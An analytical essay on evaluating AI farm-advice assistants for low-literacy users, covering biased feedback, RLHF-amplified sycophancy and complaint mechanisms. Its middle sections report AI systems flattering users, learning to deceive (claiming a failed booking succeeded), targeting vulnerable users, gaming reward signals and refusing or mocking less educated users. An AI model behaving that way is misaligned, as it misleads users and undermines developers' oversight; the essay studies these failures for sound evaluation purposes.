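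Many farmers were also polite to the program. Six called it "didi", or elder sister, and questions often began with "please". If people feel they owe courtesy to the assistant itself, taking away the human interviewer won't remove all the bias.

*First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces for Public Service Access* (C R, Voora and colleagues, 2025) compared two apps about welfare schemes: Prabodhini, a voice assistant the researchers had built on a language model, and myScheme, a form-based government app. Participants in a pilot had struggled with rating scales, so the researchers instead asked 15 cleaners, guards and other workers on a South Indian university campus to choose between the apps. Thirteen chose Prabodhini as the app they would rather use frequently, and 14 chose it as the one they felt more confident with.

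The researchers sensibly didn't tell participants which app was the team's own, but the team members who ran the sessions knew. The team had also recruited the workers through the university's maintenance division, which may have made some workers careful about what they said.

Politeness doesn't affect the task times. The nine people who found a welfare scheme with both apps averaged 44 seconds with Prabodhini and 118 with myScheme, and all nine were faster with Prabodhini. But the times excluded waiting for data, and timing stopped when a list of schemes appeared. Only two people went on to the tasks of checking their eligibility and working out how to apply. The test therefore shows that people could get a list quickly, but provides almost no evidence about whether they understood it.

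It also doesn't show that conversation beats forms. Twelve of the 15 participants spoke Telugu, which Prabodhini supported and myScheme didn't, so a Telugu version of the form might have closed much of the gap. C R and colleagues describe all the participants as low-literate, but eight had at least ten years of schooling. None of the three participants without schooling could use myScheme, and two of them had trouble with Prabodhini's microphone.

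Both tests lasted an hour or less per person, so neither shows whether people would keep using the assistant. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a longer trial of a WhatsApp chatbot that combines readings from sensors in the field with farming advice. Farmers had a dashboard for 15 days and then the chatbot for another 15. They had largely stopped looking at the dashboard by the second week, but used the chatbot nearly every day. Everyone got the chatbot second, so a change in the weather or the crop could have contributed to the difference. Starting half of the farmers on the chatbot would have dealt with this problem. The chatbot also sent alerts that invited a response, which could also have increased its use.

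### FarmerChat's own evaluations

Digital Green's FarmerChat had about 15,000 users in four countries when its makers described it in 2024. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports over a million users by February 2026, and Devex reports more than 10 million questions.

Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer.Chat*, report the early evaluations, mostly from Kenya. Eleven of the 12 authors worked for Digital Green. In January 2024 they held 14 focus groups with 199 users, all of whom were asking at least two questions a week, so the groups left out anyone who had tried the assistant and found it useless. That August they phoned a less select group of 20 people who had asked at least one question in the past month. Sixteen were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. For a second round of 20 people, they report 18 satisfied and four neutral, which totals 22 rather than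 20.

They assessed the answers separately, mostly by computer. FarmerChat looks up documents before it replies, so a language model broke each answer into statements and checked whether those documents supported them. Nearly 80% of answers scored high on this test, and 67% scored high on relevance to the question. Singh and colleagues say that such scores agreed closely with human judgments in a check of 1,000 questions. However, an answer that matches its source can still be wrong for a particular farm.

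They also used a readability formula based on word and sentence length, which rated most answers as fairly easy to read. But the formula was designed for written English and can't show whether someone understood a voice message in Swahili. Users in the focus groups and interviews complained about technical language and complicated measurements.

FarmerChat collects feedback through a thumbs up or down, followed by a star rating and an optional comment. Singh and colleagues don't report how many users press these buttons, or whether users who can't read press them less often.

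Changes to the app can also make its usage logs misleading. In February 2024, Digital Green began showing suggested follow-up questions that users could tap. At peak periods these made up more than 45% of all interactions. Tapping a suggestion takes much less effort than asking a question, so a rise in total interactions doesn't show that people found the advice more useful.

### Checking farmers' accounts against stored answers

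60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) checks behaviour better. The research firm phoned 450 Kenyan users from a list Digital Green supplied. Interviewers could see each farmer's last three questions but not FarmerChat's answers. They asked whether the farmer remembered a question and what he or she had done as a result. Analysts then compared the farmer's account with the stored answer.

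Nearly everyone (432 people) remembered at least one question, and about two-thirds of them said they had acted on the answer. Of the 282 reported actions, 39% matched the advice completely, 41% partly and 20% not at all. The complete matches number about 110, or a quarter of the people interviewed. The headline figure, that seven in ten had applied advice in the past month, makes the results look better.

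Even some of the report's examples are doubtful. One farmer asked how many meals a day a dairy cow should have, and FarmerChat recommended two or three. The farmer reported raising the cows' feed from 50 to 70 kilograms a day, which FarmerChat hadn't recommended.

Some farmers' accounts will also match the assistant's answer by chance. A farmer who asks about fertiliser will probably apply fertiliser whatever the assistant says. An evaluator could measure this by also comparing each account with an answer given to someone else on the same topic. If 80% of accounts match the farmer's own answer and 60% match the other one, ordinary farming practice explains most of the matches.

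The bigger problem for this subject is that about 51% of the farmers surveyed had been to a university or polytechnic, and only 1%, about five people, had no schooling. Text search was among the most useful features for 80% of the farmers, and voice search for only 19%. But across FarmerChat as a whole, voice questions outnumber text questions five to one, according to ISDM's *Ask, and they receive*. 60 Decibels concludes that the app isn't reaching the farmers with the lowest literacy. The survey may also have missed some of them, since its response rate was only 19%.

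The results also suggest that satisfaction is a poor guide to understanding. Women were keener than men to recommend FarmerChat, but fewer of them found all the information easy to understand (58% against 66%), and more of them asked for simpler language. They were much more likely to have heard about the app at a training session. They may have valued that personal contact or felt more obliged to praise the app, but the survey can't separate these explanations. People who had never used such a service reported fewer problems than those who had, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the app with.

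The report classes 61% of farmers as "meaningful users" based entirely on their opinions. To qualify, a farmer had to give a high recommendation score, say that most or all of their needs were met, and credit the app with a much better season. The label is easy to misread as a finding about behaviour.

### When someone else speaks for the user

According to the Rockefeller Foundation, FarmerChat's first users were more than 5,000 Indian extension workers, who also gave the first feedback. ISDM reports that farmers with little land are less likely to own smartphones, so they still put their questions to extension workers. The log then contains the worker's wording, and any rating is her opinion. She can say whether the answer was useful for her job, but not whether the farmer understood it, unless she checked.

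Intermediaries do notice real problems. In Singh and colleagues' interviews, a woman who advises other farmers asked for simple English and less mathematics for the sake of those who hadn't been to school. Her warning is useful, but she was guessing at what others would find hard, so the developer still has to play those farmers the answer and check whether they understand it.

ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for India's community health workers, raises the same issue. In a study published in 2025, Ramjee and colleagues, some of whom helped make the chatbot, interviewed health workers and their supervisors and analysed the chat logs. Workers asked the chatbot basic or sensitive questions that they hesitated to ask a supervisor, and they treated its answers as authoritative. The study is good evidence about what health workers need, but it doesn't show what the families they visit thought of the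 advice.

Raters who speak the user's language are even further removed from the user. Pariksha collected 90,000 human judgments of 30 language models in ten Indian languages. The raters agreed fairly well with an AI judge about which of two answers was better, but less well when they scored answers one at a time. Precision Development, a non-profit that works on digital advice for farmers, reports that a related project, HealthPariksha, tested medical chatbots with questions from Indian patients and had experts review the answers for accuracy and safety. Such raters can catch bad Hindi or a dangerous dose, but they can't tell from reading an answer on a screen how much of it a listener would remember.

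A trial in Uganda may show how much difference an intermediary makes to farming. Dulin and Sankar (2026), in *Adoption and Impacts of a Digital Information Technology*, planned to have farmers in ten villages use a digital farming tool on their own phones, while in another ten a lead farmer would use it for them. Ten more villages would not have the tool. This is a small number of villages for detecting changes in harvests, but it may be enough to show whether the two groups with the tool use different features.

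### Frameworks and larger trials

Precision Development has proposed a three-part framework for evaluating farm-advice chatbots. The first part tests the chatbot's answers. Experts check a set of questions and reference answers, a language model scores the chatbot's answers against the reference answers, and an expert scores a sample to see whether the model's scores can be trusted. The second part follows users from when they discover the chatbot to when they return to it. A few people try it first, to catch obvious faults, and then larger and more varied groups take part in observation, surveys and experiments. The third part covers technical matters such as delays and breakdowns.

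The order makes sense, because surveying 500 farmers about an app is of little use if none of them can find its microphone button. The framework also calls for users with different levels of digital literacy, but it doesn't separate digital literacy from reading ability and has no guidance on hiding who made the chatbot. A team could therefore follow it and still collect answers from people who read well and are being polite to the chatbot's makers.

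The Agency Fund, which finances technology for social programmes, has a similar framework with four levels: the model, the product, the effect on users and the effect on outcomes such as income. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, farmers may be unable to operate an app that uses an accurate model, or they may like an app that doesn't improve their harvest.

Developers have made the most progress on testing the model. According to CGAP, Digital Green is building an openly available set of questions with expert-checked answers. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* reports that Digital Green is also evaluating material from its collection of more than 100,000 voice notes. The recordings matter because written questions don't test speech recognition, which needed correcting more than a third of the time in FarmChat.

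The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) and Digital Green are testing FarmerChat with users in India and Kenya in a 2025–2027 project. Researchers watch farmers and extension agents use it in the field, hold group sessions, run surveys and study the logs. Reviewers also ask whether farmers could afford the advice and obtain what it recommends. Rural 21 reports that, in early observations, voice was particularly important for farmers with less education, and women benefited when other users introduced them to the app. The official results were still to come. Because Digital Green is a partner in the testing, the report should state who chose the participants and who analysed their answers.

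Larger trials will measure effects on farming. One is the Kenyan trial in 600 villages. Abate (2026) registered another, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, covering 317 villages and more than 2,600 households. To learn whether an assistant helps people who can't read, the researchers would have to test participants' reading at the start and include enough non-readers to analyse separately.

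### A plan that repairs the weaknesses

No evaluation in this table combined a blind comparison of versions with separate results for people with low literacy.

| Evaluation | Who ran it | What was hidden | Separate results for low literacy | What opinions could be checked against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FarmChat, 2018 | Its makers, with a charity | Nothing | Preferences only | Logs |
| Prabodhini, 2025 | Its makers | Which app was theirs | No | Task times |
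| FarmerChat, 2024 | Its makers | Nothing | No | Logs and automated scores |
| FarmerChat, 2025 | 60 Decibels, with its makers | The app's answers, from interviewers | No | Stored answers |
| FarmerChat, 2025–2027 | IFPRI, with its makers | No blinding described | Not yet published | Logs and expert review |

A developer of a voice assistant for farmers could combine the best parts of these studies as follows:

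1. Hire an outside organisation to list everyone in 20 villages who has used the assistant, including those who borrowed a phone, asked through an extension agent or gave up.
2. Ask each person in private to read a short pesticide label and explain it. Record schooling and smartphone experience separately. Invite 200 people who can't manage the label and 100 who can.
3. Give an agronomist 200 randomly chosen call recordings, without any user ratings. Count a misheard question as a fault.
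4. Let each participant ask the assistant a question about her own farm. Use teach-back before asking for her opinion.
5. Run a blinded tricot comparison of the current version, a new version and a local extension agent's advice, all in the same language.
6. Ask what she did about her question one or two weeks later, by phone if she has her own and otherwise in person. Have a reviewer compare her account with the answer she received and with somebody else's answer on the same topic, without knowing which was hers.
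7. Over the next month, use planted faults with people who have agreed to them.
8. Publish the results for people with low literacy separately, along with the number who couldn't be reached and every report of harm.

With 200 participants, the margin of error for a percentage is about seven points, or somewhat more because neighbours tend to have similar experiences. That is enough to show whether most people understand the advice, but not to rule out rare dangers. If none of the 200 makes a dangerous mistake in teach-back, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 people for an assistant with a million such users.

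## What happens when a model is trained on this feedback?

Developers can use ratings to judge an assistant and to train it to earn better ones. Biased ratings mislead the people who read them, and training on those ratings also makes the assistant produce more of whatever users rewarded.

### From ratings to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a question, the developer's software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. People can't rate every answer, so the scores come from a reward model. The reward model can learn from the comparisons described earlier, and also from icons that users tap, by predicting how likely an answer is to get a tap.

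Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model at Meta on the hearts that users can add to a chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, so the team over-represented those messages in its million training examples.

Training can turn a small bias into a large one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$ becomes

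$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability before training, $r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ is how hard the developer trains, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a farmer wrongly believes that yellow leaves always need urea. Before training, the model agrees with her 30% of the time and corrects her 70%. If the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction, the trained model will agree 54% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 76% at $\beta = 2$ and 90% at $\beta = 3$. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time before training, $\beta = 2$ would raise that to 7%. The same difference in reward therefore increases agreement with false beliefs more when the model is unsure of the facts, as it may be about a local pest.

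### When politeness changes the result

Suppose that half the users approve of every answer out of politeness, and the rest are honest. If honest users approve of 80% of version A's answers and 60% of version B's, the developer sees

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 90\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 80\%$$

A still wins, but its lead has shrunk from 20 points to 10. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual significance level, each version needs about

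$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

ratings. That is about 78 with honest users and 196 with the polite ones, or 2.5 times as many. Politeness of this kind costs the developer data but doesn't change which version wins.

Now suppose B is the newest version and users know it, so 80% of them approve of whatever it says. B's approval rate becomes $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 92\%$, which is higher than A's 90%.

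Hiding which version is new solves that problem, but users may also give higher ratings to answers that thank them, praise their farming or agree with them. Users still see those features when they don't know which version is new, and a reward model can learn that the features predict approval.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

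The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of the changes, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. The test was unlikely to catch the problem, since users who reward flattery during training will also reward it in a trial. A developer needs at least one check that doesn't depend on users' approval, such as an agronomist's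 review.

Users in a live test gave Meta's chatbot 28% more hearts after it was trained on this feedback, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When Han and colleagues trained the model too strongly to get hearts, it began ending messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later report on Meta's social chatbots, calls models that predict such reactions unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when chatbots say flattering things. They also gave it to the final answer rather than to the clarifying questions before it, so the reward model scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. That would be a serious fault in a farming assistant, which may need to ask about the soil before it can recommend a fertiliser.

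People don't reward agreement everywhere, though. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human comparisons. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often the user was right. The collections differed most when users made invalid moral or personal claims. For these claims, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can vote, and −2.3 points among annotators recruited in five countries to capture diverse values.

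So asking people for feedback doesn't inevitably produce sycophancy; it depends partly on the choice of raters and instructions. But these raters judged written answers, so we can't tell from the results what farmers who don't read would prefer. A weak average preference is only partly reassuring, because training can amplify it a lot.

### Can a model learn to exploit particular users?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement to give in, but the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity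 showed no change.

In another scenario, which is closer to a farmer's situation, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter such conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and began talking people out of their trips. A farmer can't see that a pesticide dose is wrong either, so her ratings could reward an assistant for stating the wrong dose with certainty.

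No real person took part in these experiments, and the researchers chose scenarios where they expected problems. They also described the susceptible users as gullible, though they report that the effect didn't depend on this description. The faults that Meta reported from its live products were much milder. Still, an assistant might be able to tell from someone's speech that she rarely contradicts it, and a developer who looks only at average results could miss how it uses that information.

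Models can also treat users differently without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching user profile before each question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of about seven percentage points across 14 models.

### Do models serve less educated users worse?

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models multiple-choice questions after a short introduction from an invented user. In one test, the introductions differed only in the user's country and schooling. The table shows the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

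| Model | No introduction | American, more schooling | Iranian, more schooling | American, less schooling | Iranian, less schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Claude Opus | 96% | 94% | 95% | 92% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 67% | 77% | 74% | 66% |

Claude did much worse for the less educated Iranian user, GPT-4 performed the same for everyone, and Llama did worse after any user introduction. In the main experiment, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from a less educated foreign user, compared with 3.6% when given no information about the user. Some of the refusals were condescending or mocked the user's English.

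These models are long out of date. Few people introduce themselves to an assistant this way, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the introductions were caricatures. But GPT-4's results suggest that developers can avoid such a gap.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated Chinese users' writing requests into English of varying quality and gave them to 34 models. Each extra point on a four-point scale for one aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary or organisation, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but weak organisation and vocabulary in the request led to the same weaknesses in the reply. A farmer who speaks her question avoids spelling mistakes, but she may still give the details in an order that the model handles badly.

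Language also affects answer quality. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that answers in Hindi and Swahili were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. This research measured the effects of stated schooling, second-language fluency and choice of language, all of which could affect the same farmer, but none of it tested people with low literacy.

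### How literate users' ratings could widen the gap

In the example of non-response, 600 of the 1,000 users read well and 400 have low literacy. The developer is choosing between two styles of answer and gets ratings from 300 of the first group and 40 of the second.

| Approval | Long and technical | Short and plain |
|---|---|---|
| Users who read well | 85% | 75% |
| Users with low literacy, honestly | 40% | 70% |
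| All 1,000 users, honestly | 67% | 73% |
| The 340 who respond, honestly | 80% | 74% |
| Weighted to all 1,000, if half of those with low literacy always approve | 79% | 79% |

The plain style is better for users as a whole, but the collected ratings favour the technical style. Training on those ratings would make the assistant worse for users with low literacy, whom it already serves worst. Some of them would then stop using it, so the next round of training would include even fewer of their ratings.

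In this example, weighting corrects for the missing responses but still produces a tie between the two styles. Politeness has halved the gap that users with low literacy report, from 30 points to 15, so their preference counts for half as much as it should.

The assistant could use a different style for each group, but this requires identifying each user's group, and the evidence on profiles and introductions suggests that doing so carries risks. Letting users ask for short or detailed answers seems safer than telling the model that they are uneducated.

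Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, another way ratings could cause a gap. Raters who know little about a subject may favour answers that confirm what they already believe, which could teach a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated.

### Replacing missing users with simulated ones

A language model can simulate a farmer with no schooling and rate thousands of answers overnight. This would be a cheap way to supply the missing feedback if the simulated farmer behaved like a real one.

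Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated customers with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Both asked an AI agent for help with online shopping tasks such as returning an order. For each level of difficulty $i$, the researchers compared the agent's success rate with real people, $h_i$, and with simulated ones, $m_i$, and averaged the gaps:

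$$\text{error} = \sum_i w_i\,|h_i - m_i|$$

where $w_i$ is the share of real users' tasks at that level. Among people aged 18 to 34, the error was 13 points for white Americans who spoke standard English, 16 for Kenyans, 18 for Nigerians, and 19 for both Indians and Black Americans who spoke African American English. The agent's own success rates didn't differ significantly between countries, so it was mainly the simulation that fitted some groups worse than others.

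The simulated customers used polite words such as "please" in 39% of their messages, about twice as often as real people. The researchers traced the failure to the customer alone in 62% of failed conversations with real people, often because of a misunderstanding, but in only 40% of failed simulated ones. Simulated farmers could therefore hide the misunderstandings a developer is looking for and make the ratings more polite.

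All the real participants spoke proficient English and typed their requests, so simulations of people who can't read may well be less accurate. Seshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Lu and others, in which simulated online shoppers acted substantially differently from real ones. Telling the simulated customers to be less polite reduced the error for some groups, but a developer needs real users to check whether such a change has worked. Simulated users are suitable for finding crashes before a field test, but they can't supply the missing opinions.

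### Finding problems, and training on something better

According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A reviewer can listen to the call to find out what, and can dismiss the complaint if it is mistaken. Training directly on a mistaken rating would teach the model the user's mistake. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any training on thumbs-up data risky.

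Ratings can also help a developer decide whether to release a new version. Across ten versions of Meta's model, the reward model's predictions of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. Han and colleagues recommend using such predictions only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because selecting on predicted hearts alone would mostly favour a cheerful tone. A fall in approval is a good reason to investigate a version, but a rise doesn't justify releasing it. A developer who always keeps the best-rated version still selects for whatever users reward, though more slowly than by training on the ratings.

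But if developers leave users with low literacy out of the training data, other people's preferences will determine how the assistant speaks to them. Paid annotators follow guidelines and may not share users' priorities, as Han and colleagues point out. When the data favours one group, a chatbot may reply to others in the wrong language. Meta's social chatbots often answered Hindi messages in English, and the reward model scored those answers higher. Nie and colleagues added training examples based on the failures, along with extra comparisons to correct the reward model, and the failure rate on a set of difficult cases fell from 75% to 1.5%.

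For these users, teach-back and blinded comparisons would probably make better training data than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. A developer could reward an answer when farmers repeat its main points correctly, whether or not they liked it. An agronomist would still have to check the advice and decide beforehand which points farmers should repeat. Otherwise, the model could score better by leaving out an instruction, such as wearing a mask. The studies here didn't test this approach, and it would produce only hundreds of judgments, compared with millions from thumbs ratings.

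Those few judgments may be more useful than they seem. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers. Reward models trained on one randomly chosen judgment per pair did as well as those trained only on unanimous ones, predicting about 71% of unanimous judgments correctly, up from 67% before training. When the same models were tested against single judgments, the improvement almost vanished (from 59% to 60%) because the test was too noisy. A developer with 300 willing farmers could therefore collect one judgment on each training example, but should collect several on each test example.

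## How can people who will not write a complaint take part in oversight?

A developer who collects good feedback can still ignore it. If fifty farmers misunderstand the assistant's answer about a pesticide dose, the developer can rewrite the answer this week, leave it until next year, or decide that fifty farmers are too few to justify a change.

*ICT-Enabled Grievance Redressal in Central India* (Marathe, O'Neill and colleagues, 2016) divides accountability into answerability, which is citizens' ability to demand an explanation from officials, and enforcement, which is their ability to impose penalties for misconduct. If an assistant tells a farmer the wrong dose, giving the answer a thumbs-down provides her with neither answerability nor enforcement. Answerability would mean that the developer has to explain the error to her, and enforcement would mean that somebody can make the developer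 correct the answer or switch the service off.

### From harm to correction

Suppose an assistant recommends a spray that burns a farmer's cotton. Before her complaint can change anything, she has to realise that the advice caused the damage, know where to report it, and be able to do so aloud without fear of losing the service. Then someone with a duty to get the advice corrected has to check her report and tell her the result.

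Noticing and reporting vary from one user to the next, but the organisation's response affects everyone who complains. Let $p$ be the chance that a harmed user notices the fault and manages to report it, and $a$ the chance that the organisation corrects the fault once anybody has reported it. If a fault harms $n$ users, who report it independently, the chance of a correction is

$$a\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]$$

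If $p$ is only 2%, a fault that harms 200 people has a 98% chance of being reported at least once. A fault that harms only five speakers of a small dialect has about a 10% chance, so faults that affect few people are the most likely to go unreported. But if $a$ is 10%, even the fault that harms 200 people has less than a 10% chance of being corrected, and teaching more farmers to complain will hardly raise that chance.

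A service can also fail while drawing few complaints. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of India's subsidised food system, which serves hundreds of millions of people. By one estimate, 32% of the food never reached them, yet the authorities registered only 8,292 complaints between 2012 and 2016.

### Can villagers make clinics improve?

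In *Power to the People*, Björkman and Svensson (2009) tested whether communities could put pressure on rural clinics in Uganda. They chose 25 of 50 clinics at random. Local charities gave people near those clinics a report card on their clinic's performance, then held meetings with villagers, with staff and with both together to agree on a plan.

According to J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*, under-five mortality was 97 per 1,000 live births in areas where communities had monitored their healthcare providers, compared with 144 elsewhere. Staff absence was 13 percentage points lower in the monitored areas. Four years later, under-five mortality there was still 23% lower.

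Another trial, at 25 other clinics, kept the meetings but left out the report cards, and had little effect. Villagers mostly asked for things that neither they nor the staff could provide, such as more funding, whereas villagers who had the cards in the earlier trial chose problems that staff could fix, such as absence and waiting times. This suggests that people need to know how a service is performing before they can make useful demands. But the two trials took place at different clinics and times, so the cards may not explain the whole difference.

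*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports a much larger trial modelled on the original. The trial covered 376 health centres, and the main comparison used 187 of these and 7,288 households. Local artists designed visual aids so that people who couldn't read could follow the report cards. The survey staff didn't know which centres were in the programme.

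After 20 months, the programme had no detectable effect on child mortality, other health outcomes, use of the centres or villagers' monitoring of staff. Quality of care and patient satisfaction each rose by less than 0.08 standard deviations. The clearest practical gain was in the supply of key medicines, which centres in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of.

Raffler and colleagues think the original trial may have had larger gains because conditions were worse at the time. Uganda's under-five mortality was 117 per 1,000 when that trial began and 59 when theirs began. In their own trial, child mortality fell in the areas where it had been highest. They also compared six settings, a small number, and found stronger effects where mortality was higher. (Their text and table are inconsistent about whether one of these trials, in India, reduced child deaths.)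 Luck may also have contributed to the original trial's larger gains, since a trial with only 50 clinics can easily exaggerate an effect.

Poor publicity is a less likely explanation. Fewer than 20% of households in the later trial had heard of the meetings, but the original meetings also drew only a small share of the population.

Villagers' lack of power helps explain why the later programme didn't lead them to put more pressure on staff. They couldn't discipline anyone, and when medicines ran out, they couldn't tell whether staff had sold them or the government had failed to deliver them. The effect on quality of care was nearly twice as large where local officials, who had authority over staff, came to the meetings. But the officials chose which meetings to attend, so this is only weak evidence that authority matters.

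Surveys can overstate how much power people feel they have. Before the programme, 81% of household heads agreed that people like them had a say in how clinics provide care, but only about a third said they had "a lot" or "some" power to improve it. Being consulted may also partly explain the patients' higher satisfaction. Similarly, farmers could rate an assistant more highly after its developer holds meetings with them, even if the assistant has not improved.

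### Phone calls that officials know about

In Telangana, India, farmers helped improve a service without complaining or organising. In 2018 the state government gave 5.7 million landowning farmers cheques to buy seed and fertiliser before the monsoon. Agricultural officers handed out the cheques, and Muralidharan and colleagues randomly chose 122 of the 498 officers for monitoring. The state's commissioner of agriculture told these officers that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers, and that the officers and their superiors would see the results.

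The call centre interviewed 22,127 farmers, including some served by the other officers for comparison. Bank records then showed what had happened to all the cheques:

| | Other officers | Effect of announcing the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers who cashed the cheque before the monsoon | 69% | +2.4 points |
| Farmers who ever cashed it | 83% | +1.3 points |

The number of farmers who missed out fell by 7.8%, and about 17,800 more farmers got their money. The calls cost $36,000, or 3.6 cents for each extra dollar that reached farmers.

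The officers must have worked harder because they knew the calls were coming. By the time the officers received their reports on the farmers' answers, farmers had already cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash. The effect might have been larger if all the officers had understood the plan. In a survey, only 28% of the monitored officers were sure that it applied to their area.

Unlike the Ugandan villagers, the callers reported to people with authority over the officers. The question was also simple, since a farmer knows whether she received a cheque. She may not know whether an assistant gave her the right dose, so calls about an assistant also need expert review. The state government wanted the payments to go well, with an election coming. A ministry that wants only good news about its assistant could make the same calls and hide the results.

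The call centre couldn't reach farmers without a listed phone number, but they benefited too. Users who are never called might also benefit if an assistant's developer corrects an answer that everyone hears. But if the calls cover only Hindi speakers, the developer could improve the Hindi version and neglect the others.

The phone answers matched the bank records in 88.6% of cases. But when Muralidharan and colleagues used the answers to compare two officers in the same district, they got a different result from the bank records about who had done better 31% of the time, largely because the samples were small. The researchers consider the calls good enough to show which officers need prompting, but not to justify serious disciplinary action without several rounds of data. The contractor also tried automated calls but dropped them because they recorded too many answers wrongly.

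### Complaint lines that accept speech

Random calls can miss a farmer with an urgent problem, so people also need a way to report problems themselves. Marathe and colleagues compared two phone services in central India. The government of Madhya Pradesh runs the CM (Chief Minister) Helpline. CGNet Swara is an independent news service on which villagers record reports for others to hear.

| Step | CM Helpline | CGNet Swara |
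|---|---|---|
| Report | To an operator, in Hindi | In a recording of up to three minutes, in any language |
| Check | The operator asks questions during the call | Moderators check the facts before publishing |
| Action | An official has seven days, then the case goes to a superior | Staff, volunteers and listeners press the official to act |
| Case counts as solved | When the caller is satisfied or can't be reached | When somebody records that the problem is over |

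A helpline operator can find the problem behind a complaint. One caller said that she had no water, and the operator learned only after several questions that a neighbour's illegal building was blocking the water tankers. The helpline also gives someone a duty to respond. But callers who don't speak Hindi have to find somebody who does. The complaint number also arrives by text message, although the operator says it aloud too.

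The helpline received about 1.76 million complaints in its first 19 months. According to officials, it closed 62% with the caller satisfied, while senior officials closed another 20% without asking the caller. If a caller doesn't answer after at least four attempts, the helpline counts the complaint as resolved, which could easily happen to a farmer who borrowed a phone to complain. Officials gave no separate figure for these cases, so some may be among the 62%. When the researchers phoned 44 complainants, only eight answered.

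CGNet Swara relies on publicity. Each complaint includes the responsible official's phone number, and listeners can call the official to ask for action. *Revisiting CGNet Swara and its Impact in Rural India* (2015), an earlier study by the same team, found that solved problems had typically lasted a year before the report and ended eight days after it. These figures exclude unsolved cases. By March 2016, the service had published 8,832 reports and 400 accounts of a solution, but some reports were not complaints, and people don't always report back when a problem is solved.

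Publicity also exposes the complainant, who has to give a name and address. The helpline doesn't publish complaints, but its website showed the name, address and phone number linked to any complaint number. The numbers ran in sequence, so the researchers were able to download 17,490 complaints. A similar leak from an assistant's complaint system could reveal who had asked about contraception or debt.

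### Helpers who can also block a complaint

Many people need help even to use a phone line. Gram Vaani, the company behind the voice service Mobile Vaani, explains that callers may not know which document contains the number a helpline asks for, and many feel intimidated by officials. Mobile Vaani carries local news, questions and feedback on government schemes, and has more than a million users, according to Grand Challenges Canada. Its volunteers help people pursue complaints because welfare schemes and their complaint procedures are hard to navigate alone (The India Forum, 2021).

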